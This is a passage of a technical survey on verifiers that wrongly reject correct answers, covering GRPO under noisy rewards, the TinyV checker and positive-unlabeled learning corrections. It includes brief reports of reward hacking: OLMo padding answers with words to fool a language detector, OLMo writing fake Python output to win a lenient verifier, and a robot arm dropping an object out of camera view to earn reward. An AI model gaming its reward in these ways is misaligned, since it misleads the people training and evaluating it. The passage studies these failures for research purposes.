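| Reward model, strength-ordered pairs | 65.2% |
| The same, without the filter for length and stock phrases | 55.5% |
| Reward model, 43,835 human comparisons | 71.8% |

The reward model learned something useful beyond length, but only after filtering. Without the first of two filters, it did worse than picking the longer response. The second filter kept only pairs whose order agreed with a reward model trained on data from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Leaving it out reduced agreement to 63.3%. The labels also mix model size with prompt quality, which can matter more than size. In a separate comparison judged by GPT-4, the 7-billion-parameter model with a better prompt beat a reference model more often than the 30-billion-parameter model with an ordinary prompt did.

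Kim and colleagues also used the reward model to choose the best of four responses when generating training data. A model fine-tuned on the selected data won 54.3% of its comparisons with Alpaca, another chat model, compared with 40.0% without the selection. This suggests that such a verifier can select more helpful chat responses. The reward model picked the true answer to 54.8% of the multiple-choice questions in TruthfulQA, which are designed to draw out false answers. Neither result shows that it can recognize a correct math solution.

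Other work deliberately trains reward models to recognize authorship. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes POLAR, which pre-trains a reward model to tell whether answers come from the same policy. The resulting reward measures closeness to a chosen target policy, and training with it raised Llama 3.1 8B's average on 20 benchmarks from 47.4% to 56.3%. Recognizing authorship can evidently help train a policy if the target is good, but, as with expert answers, an answer close to the target can still be wrong.

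None of these papers tests whether a verifier trained only on strength-ordered pairs can rank a model's correct solutions above the same model's wrong ones. That test would remove most clues to authorship. A harder test would pair correct answers from the weaker model with wrong answers from the stronger one. A verifier that had learned only to recognize which model wrote an answer would choose wrongly almost every time.

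## What a biased verifier does to answer selection and reinforcement learning

A verifier that scores correct work too low can still be useful, because best-of-N selection depends only on how the candidates rank, and reinforcement learning depends mainly on the differences between their rewards. A bias is harmful when it changes that ranking or those differences.

### Combining step scores

A constant labeling rate doesn't change how an outcome reward model ranks solutions, but its effect on a PRM's ranking depends on how the developer combines the step scores. Suppose the labeling rate is 0.7 for every correct step, so a step with probability p of being correct scores 0.7p. If the developer scores each solution by its lowest-scoring step, every solution's score is multiplied by 0.7 and the ranking stays the same.

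If the developer multiplies the step scores, the score of a solution with n steps is 0.7^n times what it should be. Five certainly correct steps multiply to 0.17 and ten to 0.028, when both products should be 1. Longer correct solutions can therefore score lower than shorter ones that are probably wrong. For example, a five-step solution with four certain steps and one that has a 20% chance of being correct scores 0.034, which is higher than the correct ten-step solution's score. The developer could fix this by dividing each step score by 0.7 before multiplying, but would need to know the labeling rate.

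*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes using the lowest score as the typical choice in earlier work. Using the lowest score is safer against this bias, but one bad score can decide the result. If a trained PRM wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps at random, a correct five-step solution avoids rejection 77% of the time and a correct ten-step solution 60% of the time.

### How much rejection best-of-N can absorb

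Best-of-N needs only one correct answer to pass the verifier. The table gives the chance that at least one of 16 answers is both correct and accepted, for a verifier that rejects correct answers at random.

| Share of the model's answers that are correct | No wrongful rejection | 40% of correct answers rejected | 90% of correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97% | 87% | 28% |
| 2% | 28% | 18% | 3% |

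Wrongly rejecting correct answers does little harm when there are plenty of them and the verifier accepts a moderate share. But wrongful rejection tends to be most common where correct answers are scarce. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites a measurement by Zhou and colleagues in which a verifier with no answer key rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest.

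### The expected reward in reinforcement learning

Most recent experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes a group of answers to each problem, the verifier gives answer i a reward r_i, and the algorithm computes its advantage:

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative ones less likely. If the reward is the verifier's score and the labeling rate c is constant, every reward is c times what it should be. The mean and standard deviation shrink by the same factor, so c cancels out of the advantages and the bias has no effect on training.

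Often the reward is a yes-or-no verdict instead, and some verdicts are wrong. Let r* be the true reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let u be the chance that the verifier rejects a correct answer and v the chance that it accepts a wrong one, and suppose that both are constant. A correct answer then earns 1 − u on average and a wrong one earns v, which gives

E[r | r*] = v + (1 − u − v) · r*

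The expected reward is J times the true reward, plus v, where J = 1 − u − v is Youden's index. Subtracting the group mean removes the added v. As long as J is positive, correct answers earn more than wrong ones on average, so training still pushes the policy in the right direction, but with a weaker signal.

A verifier that rejects 40% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones has J = 0.6, so the average reward gap between right and wrong answers shrinks by 40%. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards makes up for part of this loss. In a large group where 20% of the answers are correct, the advantage gap falls from 2.5 to 1.85, a loss of 26%.

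### Groups that teach nothing

In practice, groups are small, and if all the answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero. With a true success rate of 0.2 and groups of eight, 83% of groups contain at least one correct answer (1 − 0.8^8). If the verifier rejects 40% of correct answers, each answer has a 0.12 probability of being rewarded, and only 64% of groups contain at least one rewarded answer (1 − 0.88^8).

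This calculation assumes that errors within a group are independent, as most of the theory does. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) tests this assumption on answers from Qwen2.5 models. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the errors had an intraclass correlation of 0.53, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the whole group shares the same error. Differences in problem difficulty may explain part of this correlation. In the extreme case, where a verifier rejects every correct answer to 40% of the problems and none to the rest, the share of groups with a reward falls to 50%.

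If the policy always solves a problem, a group of eight answers should all have an advantage of zero and provide no training signal. But if the verifier randomly rejects 40% of correct answers, the group gets mixed rewards 98% of the time, and training discourages the rejected answers. Over many groups, these effects cancel out if the rejections are random, but add up if the verifier rejects one style of answer more often than another.

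### Slower learning or lower final accuracy

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used the expected reward to predict a whole training run. Let p be the policy's chance of answering a given problem wrongly. In their simplest case, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, GRPO changes p at the rate

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · [p(1 − p)]²

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, however small, p falls toward 0. If J is zero, p has no systematic direction, and if J is negative, p rises toward 1. On this account, noise with a positive J affects the speed of learning but not where it ends.

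They tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-3B with about 10,000 Python problems, randomly flipping a test suite's verdicts. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The accuracies below are averages over five runs of 1,410 steps.

| Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
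| 70% | None | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| None | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Even a verifier that rejected 70% of correct answers improved the policy. Rejecting correct answers also did less harm than accepting wrong ones at the same J, which is mildly reassuring because naive labeling mostly makes verifiers too harsh. However, the equations imply that wrongful rejection does more harm late in training. With any wrongful rejection, the error rate eventually falls in proportion to 1/t instead of 1/t². The runs were probably too short to show this, and Rad and colleagues leave open whether the noisy runs would have caught up.

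The prediction also assumes that nothing limits how far training moves the policy. Many developers add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. Rad and colleagues show that the final error rate then depends on J, because a weaker reward cannot move the policy as far.

In other experiments, gaps remained despite more training effort. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* describes training two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K using GRPO, with both kinds of error. Sampling many more answers per problem did not remove the loss in accuracy. El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, call reinforcement learning "highly sensitive" to noisy rewards. According to the survey, random flips lowered their models' scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. They used a KL penalty but left out GRPO's usual limit on the size of each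 update, and restoring that limit recovered about 6 points.

The effect of wrong rewards also depends on the model being trained. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions and still raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on a set of MATH problems from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30%, although J (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) was still 0.4.

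Results on Qwen models may understate the harm from noise. In another experiment in the survey, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH problems when trained with random rewards, compared with 29.1 with correct ones. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse with random rewards. Researchers disagree about the cause, and one explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model.

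*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* credits Zhu and Kang with showing that false negatives led to earlier claims that training tolerates completely wrong labels. Some of the "wrong" reference answers were correct model answers that a checker had rejected. According to the survey, 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers in Zhu and Kang's data were right. Genuinely wrong references lowered average accuracy by 1.5 points when they made up 10% of the data and by 9.8 points when they made up all of it.

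### TinyV: a checker that rejects correct answers

The experiments with random flips don't show how often a real checker makes such mistakes. *TinyV* examines this for Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based program. The researchers sampled four answers to each of more than 250,000 math problems and had two language models re-examine those the program rejected. They counted a rejection as wrongful only if both models judged the answer correct. A manual check of 200 such cases found one mistake.

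The earlier 38.5% figure is a share of the rejected answers, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of all answers. It also differs from u, the share of correct answers that the program rejects. With about a million answers and 87,000 wrongful rejections, u was at least about 10%. This fits other results in *Checking the Checkers*, where rule-based programs accept 86% to 93% of correct math answers on average. On general science questions, they accept only 35% to 58%.

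The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on 5,000 difficult problems, sampling eight answers per problem. On average, the checker wrongly rejected 20% of all answers during training. Early in training, it accepted none of the eight answers for 50% of the problems, while the language models judging the same answers accepted none for only 35%. The remaining 15% of problems therefore had a correct answer that produced no training signal. This gap narrowed later in training.

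*TinyV* also offers a proof that wrongful rejection slows learning. It measures progress by how much each step changes the policy, calculated as the KL divergence between the policies before and after the step. According to the theorem, if success under true rewards rises at every step but never doubles, each step with true rewards changes the policy more than the matching step with wrongful rejections.

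The proof has a gap. It expresses the change as a function of the success rates at two successive steps, then lowers both rates by the same amount to get from true to noisy rewards. That is valid only if the noise lowers both rates equally, which the theorem does not assume. A larger change is also not necessarily an improvement. The calculation with groups of eight supports the same conclusion more simply.

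The remedy is a small language model, also called TinyV, that gives a second opinion whenever the rule-based program rejects an answer. It has 1.5 billion parameters and adds 6% to the training time. The researchers selected 5,000 training problems on which the program was known to make wrongful rejections and compared the two rewards:

| Model and source of reward | HardVerify-Math | MATH | AMC | OlympiadBench | Average |
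|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, rules only | 58.6% | 72.4% | 44.6% | 31.7% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, rules and TinyV | 68.7% | 73.4% | 43.4% | 32.4% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only | 62.7% | 79.8% | 48.2% | 38.0% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules and TinyV | 69.1% | 80.8% | 53.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from HardVerify-Math, the researchers' own set of 250 problems whose answers are hard for programs to check. On the other three benchmarks, the average gain is 0.2 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second. Prime Verifier graded those three, so it may have missed some correct answers there too. The results are good evidence that correcting wrongful rejections helps on the kinds of problems where they occur, but weak evidence that it improves mathematical ability in general, particularly since the training problems were chosen to contain such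 errors.

### When the verifier rejects some kinds of correct work

A verifier trained on weak-model labels is unlikely to reject correct answers at random. Suppose a policy can solve a problem by an ordinary method or an unusual one, and the verifier accepts no wrong answers. The numbers are the same as for the easy and hard steps in the earlier example. The ordinary method is right 60% of the time and the verifier accepts 90% of its correct answers, so its average reward is 0.54. The unusual method is right 90% of the time, but the verifier accepts only 30% of its correct answers, so its average reward is 0.27.

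A policy that uses each method half the time is right 75% of the time. Training favors the ordinary method because it receives twice as much reward, and if the policy comes to use only that method, its accuracy falls to 60%. At the start, though, the verifier accepts 54% of correct answers and no wrong ones, so J is 0.54 and the theory for constant error rates predicts improvement. The policy may also get better at the ordinary method during training, which would offset some of the loss, but it still learns to prefer work that the weak labeler could confirm.

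In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a verifier rejects correct answers because of their style. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add decimal numbers, starting from a success rate of about 20%. One verifier rejected correct answers that contained a common formatting mark. The models first learned to avoid the mark and then reached about the same accuracy as models trained with a perfect verifier.

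Another verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, so at first it rejected nearly everything. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, but more slowly than with the formatting rule.

These results are reassuring about accuracy, but in both tests the policy could avoid rejection without getting worse at arithmetic. An unusual proof method, by contrast, may have no equally good substitute that the verifier accepts. The Chinese answers also show that a policy can stay accurate while changing in an unwanted way. Egashira and colleagues point out that if a verifier rejects everything from one domain, training in that domain cannot improve the policy.

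A verifier that rejects correct answers more often on hard problems changes which problems contribute to learning, because GRPO compares answers to the same problem and the policy cannot choose its problems. If the policy solves a hard problem 5% of the time, a perfect verifier rewards at least one answer in 34% of groups of eight. If the verifier accepts only 30% of the correct answers, the share falls to 11%. For an easy problem with a 50% success rate and 90% acceptance, the share stays above 99%. Training therefore concentrates on problems that the policy can already solve.

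Wrongful acceptance can be worse than wrongful rejection because the policy can learn to cause it. When Egashira and colleagues had the verifier accept any answer containing the word "python", OLMo began writing Python-like code with made-up output, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero. Making a harsh verifier more lenient can therefore backfire. *Checking the Checkers* describes a comparison by Huang and colleagues in which a rule-based checker limited the policy's final accuracy, while a fine-tuned language-model judge accepted more and more wrong answers.

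### Rewarding individual steps

A PRM can also reward each step during reinforcement learning. The standard method sums the rewards that follow a step. If the scores are positive, a longer solution gets more reward just for having more steps, whereas multiplying the scores penalizes length.

Cheng and colleagues found that training collapsed almost immediately when they summed the step scores from a process reward model (PRM). The PRM was trained on human labels from PRM800K, so false-negative labels from a weak model did not cause the collapse. In one example, steps that planned the solution scored well and steps that carried it out scored badly, so the policy learned to plan without solving. Using the lowest score among the remaining steps instead of the sum prevented this, and it matched the performance of training with an answer checker in 30% as many training steps.

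Using the lowest step score has a drawback here too, because one wrongly rejected step sets the reward for every step before it. Cheng and colleagues do not measure this effect, but they got their best model by adding rewards based on checking the answer for 10% of the problems.

Rewarding only the final answer also treats the correct steps in a failed solution as negatives. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,000 failed solutions and found that 88% began with at least one correct step and that, on average, the first 34% of the steps were correct. They use a PRM only to locate the first error, then give partial credit for the steps before it. If the PRM wrongly rejects an early step, the correct steps after it lose that credit, but ordinary GRPO would not have given them any. Wrongful rejections therefore do less harm here than in a method that uses every step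 score as a reward. The method outperformed both answer-only rewards and earlier PRM methods on several benchmarks.

### Why zero rewards sometimes work

A zero reward still changes the policy in GRPO, because it becomes a negative advantage whenever another answer in the group earns a 1. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained three models only by penalizing wrong answers, and this often matched or beat GRPO. The penalties move probability from the rejected answer to others that were already likely under the model. When a verifier rejects a correct answer, the penalty therefore moves probability away from correct work, although the paper does not test mislabeled answers.

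In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) studied policies that learn from a fixed set of recordings, only some of which have reward labels. They gave every unlabeled recording a reward of zero, even if it showed useful behavior. This often worked well in simulated robot locomotion, navigation and manipulation, without any learned reward model. According to their analysis, the false zeros bias the rewards, but the additional recordings reduce sampling error and cover more situations.

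The recordings remain useful because they show what each action leads to. Suppose an unlabeled recording shows a robot reaching a door, and a labeled one shows that going through the door earns a reward. The algorithm can combine them and learn that walking to the door is valuable, even though the unlabeled recording was assigned a reward of zero. In tasks that reward only success at the end, zero is also the correct reward for most steps.

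GRPO with one reward per answer has no such second source of information, because it treats the whole answer as a single action. If a correct answer is wrongly given zero reward, that zero is the only information GRPO gets about it. The robotics result is more relevant to methods that estimate the value of partial solutions, but two written solutions rarely share exactly the same intermediate text, so these methods have fewer chances than in robotics to connect an unlabeled solution to a confirmed one.

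## Corrections that treat doubtful examples as unlabeled

Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning leaves an unconfirmed example unlabeled instead of giving it a 0. It relies on the share α of examples that are correct and on the confirmed examples, which show what correct work looks like. These are enough to estimate how much wrong work a verifier accepts, even if nobody has identified any wrong examples.

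### The unbiased PU risk

The derivation goes back to du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama (2014), and Xu and Denil restate it for reward learning. Write ℓ₁ for the loss on an example when the target is 1 and ℓ₀ for the loss when the target is 0. With every label known, the verifier's expected loss, or risk, would be

R = α · E_pos[ℓ₁] + (1 − α) · E_neg[ℓ₀]

where E_pos and E_neg are averages over correct and wrong examples. Nobody can compute the second term without a set of wrong examples. But an unlabeled set, drawn from all the examples with their labels hidden, mixes both kinds in the proportions α and 1 − α:

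E_unl[ℓ₀] = α · E_pos[ℓ₀] + (1 − α) · E_neg[ℓ₀]

Solving this for its last term and substituting the result into the first formula gives

R = α · E_pos[ℓ₁] + E_unl[ℓ₀] − α · E_pos[ℓ₀]

The middle term penalizes every high score, as naive labeling does. The last term subtracts the part of that penalty that fell on correct examples. If the labeling rate is the same for every correct example (the SCAR assumption), the confirmed examples are a representative sample of the correct ones and can replace them in both E_pos terms. The estimate is then unbiased, meaning it is right on average.

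For example, let ℓ₀ be 1 if the verifier accepts an answer and 0 if it rejects it. Suppose α, the fraction of unlabeled answers that are correct, is 0.4, and the verifier accepts 90% of the confirmed positives and 42% of the unlabeled answers. Accepted correct answers should make up 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 of the unlabeled set, which leaves 0.42 − 0.36 = 0.06 for accepted wrong answers. Wrong answers make up 60% of the set, so the verifier accepts one in ten of them. Labeling every unlabeled answer as negative would have counted the whole 42% as mistakes.

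When a rule splits one pool into confirmed and unconfirmed examples, the unlabeled average must include both. In the earlier count of 1,000 steps, 600 were correct and the rule confirmed 420. For an average over all 1,000 steps, α is 0.6. Only 31% of the 580 unconfirmed steps are correct, so averaging over those steps alone while keeping α = 0.6 would make the correction almost twice as large as it should be.

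### When the estimate falls below zero

If the developer sets α to 0.5 instead of 0.4, the amount subtracted rises to 0.45, and the estimated share of accepted wrong work becomes −0.03, which is impossible.

Even the right α does not prevent this in a large network. With cross-entropy, ℓ₀ has no upper limit. It is 2.3 at a score of 0.9 and 6.9 at 0.999. A network that memorizes the confirmed examples can increase the subtracted term indefinitely by pushing their scores toward 1. The training loss then keeps falling while the verifier learns nothing about other examples.

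Kiryo and colleagues (2017) therefore stop the estimated negative risk from going below zero:

R_nn = α · E_pos[ℓ₁] + max(0, E_unl[ℓ₀] − α · E_pos[ℓ₀])

This is the non-negative PU estimator. Training uses small batches, where the difference can fall below zero by chance, so Xu and Denil use a version that replaces the 0 with a small negative tolerance, −β. If the difference for a batch falls below −β, their algorithm makes an update that raises it.

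The floor does not correct a wrong α. With α at 0.5 and 90% of the positives accepted, the verifier can accept 45% of the unlabeled set without any penalty. Correct work accounts for 36% of the set, so the other 9% is wrong work, and the verifier now accepts 15% of all wrong examples instead of 10%. If α is too low, the verifier is penalized for accepting correct work. At 0.3, only 0.27 is subtracted from the penalty, and part of the remaining 0.15 comes from correct work.

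Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified and Stable Risk Minimization Framework for Weakly Supervised Learning*, avoid the subtraction. They compute the loss that a perfect classifier would have on each set and penalize any deviation from it, above or below. In the example, a perfect verifier would accept 40% of the unlabeled set, so accepting 42% is off by 0.02, as accepting 38% would be. The method still needs α, and it requires a loss for which ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ always add up to the same constant, which rules out cross-entropy.

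### Where α comes from

The training data alone cannot determine α, for the same reason that it cannot separate a step's chance of being correct from its labeling rate. If a rule confirms 42% of all steps, 60% may be correct with a labeling rate of 0.7, or 84% may be correct with a labeling rate of 0.5.

The usual solution is to assume that some recognizable kind of example is always correct. Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, use an estimator of this type by Garg and colleagues. They first train a classifier to separate confirmed positives from unlabeled examples. For each possible cut-off score, they divide the share of unlabeled examples that score above it by the share of confirmed positives that do, and take the lowest ratio as α. If 8% of the unlabeled examples and 20% of the confirmed positives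 score above some cut-off, the ratio is 0.4.

In theory, this ratio is never lower than α, and it equals α only if no wrong example scores above the cut-off. If a tenth of the unlabeled examples above the cut-off are wrong, an α of 0.4 is estimated as 0.44. A verifier that gives its highest scores to some fluent but wrong solutions would therefore lead to an overestimate of α, and the PU loss would then make the verifier more lenient.

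People can estimate the share of unconfirmed steps that are correct without the assumption by checking a random sample. If about 31% are correct, a sample of 100 steps gives a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. This costs far less than labeling the training set, but a new sample would be needed if the mix of problems changed or a better model wrote the solutions.

### When the rule mostly confirms easy work

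Knowing α exactly is not enough if the labeling rate varies. The earlier test set has 500 easy steps, of which 300 are correct and 270 confirmed, and 500 hard steps, of which 450 are correct but only 135 confirmed, so the true α is 0.75. The table shows the results of applying the unbiased formula to three simple verifiers, with errors counted as 0 or 1.

| Verifier | Error rate according to the PU formula | True error rate |
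|---|---|---|
| Accepts easy steps, rejects hard ones | 25% | 65% |
| Accepts everything | 25% | 25% |
| Rejects easy steps, accepts hard ones | 75% | 35% |

The formula does not distinguish the first verifier from the second, and it rates the third far below the first even though the third makes about half as many errors. It treats the confirmed steps as representative of all correct steps, but two thirds of the confirmed steps are easy, while most correct steps are hard.

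Applying the formula separately to easy steps (α = 0.6) and hard steps (α = 0.9) gives the right error rates for all three. So a developer can still use the method if they can sort examples into groups that each have a roughly constant labeling rate, but they have to estimate α for every group.

### Robot reward models

Xu and Denil used the non-negative estimator to train the discriminator in GAIL, with the expert's recordings as positives and the policy's as unlabeled examples:

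α · E_expert[ℓ₁] + max(−β, E_policy[ℓ₀] − α · E_expert[ℓ₀])

(Where the paper writes this loss out in logarithms, it swaps the expert and policy averages inside the maximum, so the form above is the one to implement.)

They tested it in simulation on a walking figure and on a robot arm that had to lift an object or stack one cube on another. The discriminator saw only camera images. Every method learned to walk. On lifting, the non-negative version learned faster than a GAIL baseline with heavy image augmentation and came close to the expert's performance. On stacking, the baseline's discriminator began to overfit after about 10 million interaction steps, and the non-negative version performed much better in the end, though short of the best possible performance.

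Xu and Denil also ran a check on the lifting task that bears more directly on verifiers. They kept some expert recordings out of training and tracked how the discriminators classified them. GAIL's discriminator kept accepting the expert recordings it had trained on but wrongly rejected more and more of the held-out ones. The PU discriminator accepted all the recordings in both sets. Both discriminators rejected held-out failures, so the PU discriminator was not simply accepting everything.

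Xu and Denil got that result with α = 0.5, a value they found by trial. The discriminator tended to classify everything as a failure when α was low and as a success when it was high. The right value should also rise during training, because an improving policy succeeds more often, but they kept α fixed and left a better treatment to later work.

They also used the estimator to keep a policy from exploiting an ordinary reward model. The positives were states with known rewards, where the reward model was reliable, and the policy's own states were unlabeled. A discriminator trained on both predicted where the reward model was unreliable and set the reward to zero there. Without the discriminator, the robot arm earned high rewards for dropping the object outside the camera's view. Training the discriminator with the policy's states as negatives suppressed too much legitimate reward. The PU version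 had the smallest reward errors on the lifting task, and its policies did about as well as policies trained on the true reward.

### ImplicitRM and missing approvals

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid assuming a constant labeling rate in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*. Their method, ImplicitRM, learns from reactions such as copying a chatbot's answer. Users may copy good factual answers but rarely copy anything from a casual conversation, even one they enjoy.

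One small network estimates p, the chance that the user likes a response. Another estimates t, the chance that the user would react to a response they liked, which is the labeling rate. If the user did not react, the chance that they liked the response anyway is

p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

This gives 0.86 for the hard step used earlier (p = 0.9, t = 0.3) and 0.13 for the easy step (p = 0.6, t = 0.9). Training uses these values as soft labels in place of zeros, updates both networks and recomputes the values.

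The paper proves that the resulting loss is unbiased if these probabilities are correct, but the data determine only their product, p · t. The two networks have the same form and input, and swapping them leaves the combined training objective unchanged, so the objective does not distinguish which one measures quality. The proof therefore takes as given the hardest part of the problem, which is estimating the two probabilities separately.

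The experiments used three datasets with known ratings. The researchers split the ratings into "liked" and "not liked", hid some of the "liked" labels, trained on what remained, and tested against the original labels. R² is 1 for a model that predicts perfectly and 0 for one that always predicts the average.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive labeling | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
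| Unbiased PU risk | 0.255 | 0.456 | 0.604 |
| Non-negative PU risk | 0.279 | 0.467 | 0.647 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

On HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, most of the gain over naive labeling comes from switching to a standard PU loss. But R² depends on the level of the scores as well as their order. Suppose half of all responses are good, and a verifier scores every good one 0.5 and every bad one 0. Its ranking is perfect, but its R² is 0.5. Naive labeling lowers all scores, so some of the improvement in the table may be a change of scale that wouldn't affect best-of-N.

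The simulation makes this more likely. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers removed positive labels at random, so every liked response had the same chance of losing its label. SCAR then holds, and an ideal naive model would still rank the responses correctly. The test therefore does not show whether ImplicitRM can handle a labeling rate that varies among good responses, which it was built to do. The simulation also contains no accidental approvals, such as misclicks, which Wang, Yang and colleagues leave to future work.

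Their ablation separately removed the possibility that an unconfirmed response was liked and the learned labeling rate. On UltraFeedback, R² fell from 0.521 to 0.446 in one case and 0.395 in the other, but the paper's text and table swap the two scores. By the paper's formulas, removing the first part should also reduce the quality network's loss to that of naive labeling, yet both reduced versions score far above the naive model's 0.146. These inconsistencies make it hard to conclude anything from the ablation about why the method works.

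ImplicitRM's advantage over the naive model was larger when fewer liked responses kept their labels. When only 10% kept them, its R² on UltraFeedback was about 0.65 higher than the naive model's. At 90%, the gap was about 0.10. The theory predicts this, since fewer missing labels leave less to correct.

The researchers also trained two chat models with GRPO, using reward models fitted to the PKU-SafeRLHF data. When ImplicitRM replaced naive labeling, Qwen2.5-7B's safety score rose from 83.8% to 92.6% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and from 76.5% to 88.3% on WildGuardMix. This comparison did not include the non-negative PU loss. Refusals count as safe, so a model that refused every request would score 100%, and the tests would not detect a reward model that rewarded refusals too highly.

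In all the experiments, the language model was frozen and only small networks on top of it were trained. In the main comparison, the frozen model was a reward model, which already represented good and bad responses differently. The method also beat naive labeling on five ordinary language models. Developers usually train the whole verifier, which gives it far more room to memorize confirmed examples, and these experiments do not test that case.

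### Findings left out of X-ray reports

Kobayashi and colleagues study a real source of missing positives. Radiologists often leave a minor finding out of a report because the doctor who ordered the X-ray asked about something else. A model trained on such reports learns to leave out minor findings too.

Two radiologists reviewed chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection, and their readings were compared with the original reports to measure how often the reports omitted findings. A finding counted as present if either radiologist thought it at least probable, which probably raises the omission rates.

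| Finding | Present but missing from the report | Share of reports without the finding where it was present |
|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 11.3% | 19.8% |
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | 38.2% | 9.9% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 43.8% | 7.2% |

The last column is the share of false zeros that naive labeling would create. Cardiomegaly has the highest omission rate but the lowest share of false zeros, presumably because most patients whose reports do not mention it do not have it.

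PU-DPO starts with a report from the model and has a language model write two versions of it, one that mentions a finding and one that doesn't. Ordinary DPO would prefer the version with the finding if the original report mentioned it, and the version without it otherwise. PU-DPO instead treats pairs as unlabeled when the original report didn't mention the finding, and applies the unbiased positive-unlabeled (PU) risk to the preference, with a floor at zero. Every unlabeled pair still pushes the model toward omitting the finding, but the confirmed pairs push harder toward including it to compensate. In a worked example in the paper, hidden positives push toward omission with a force of 0.09 and confirmed positives push toward inclusion with 0.15, leaving a net push of 0.06 toward inclusion, the same as fully correct labels would have produced.

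In a controlled test, Kobayashi and colleagues took X-rays with known findings, deleted the finding from some positive reports at random, and gave PU-DPO the true α. Sensitivity is the share of real findings that the trained model reports, and specificity is the share of healthy cases in which it reports no finding.

| Finding | Mentions deleted | DPO: sensitivity / specificity | PU-DPO: sensitivity / specificity |
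|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | None | 75% / 94% | 76% / 95% |
| Pleural effusion | 30% | 73% / 93% | 76% / 95% |
| Cardiomegaly | None | 77% / 88% | 80% / 86% |
| Cardiomegaly | 30% | 68% / 91% | 78% / 87% |

PU-DPO lost almost no sensitivity. Ordinary DPO lost nine points on cardiomegaly but only two on pleural effusion, so it was sometimes nearly good enough in this test. A version of DPO designed to resist noisy preferences in general did worse than ordinary DPO on pleural effusion, with a sensitivity of 63%. It gives less weight to pairs whose labels disagree with the model's predictions, which helps only if those predictions are already accurate enough to identify the wrong labels.

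The researchers also tried wrong values of α on pleural effusion with 20% of mentions deleted. At 0.4 instead of 0.5, sensitivity fell from 76% to 69%, the same as for ordinary DPO. The results match because setting α to 0.4 assumes that no positive labels are missing. Half the cases were positive and a fifth of those had lost their label, so 40% of cases were confirmed positives. At 0.6, sensitivity rose to 81% and specificity fell from 95% to 93%. The paper recommends erring low in one passage and high in another. Which is better depends on whether a missed finding or a false alarm does more harm.

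With real omissions, PU-DPO had a higher F1 than ordinary DPO in 17 of 18 combinations of dataset, model and finding, and tied in the other. The gains ranged from 0.2 to 5.3 points. These tests left out the cases that matter most here, where the report did not mention the finding. To test those, Kobayashi and colleagues used 500 X-rays that five radiologists had labeled, and counted how often the models reported findings that the original reports had missed.

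On this set, PU-DPO recovered more missed cases of atelectasis than ordinary DPO did, but no more cases of cardiomegaly. A violation of SCAR, the correction's main assumption, may explain the failure on cardiomegaly. A statistical test found that X-rays with reported and unreported cardiomegaly looked different (p = 0.016). It detected no difference for the other two findings, though it had only 20 unreported effusions. The researchers say the sample is too small to establish consistent improvements.

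They had allowed for some variation by dividing the findings into seven subtypes, such as "small left pleural effusion", each with its own α and labeling rate. The division was evidently too coarse for cardiomegaly, which had only one subtype.

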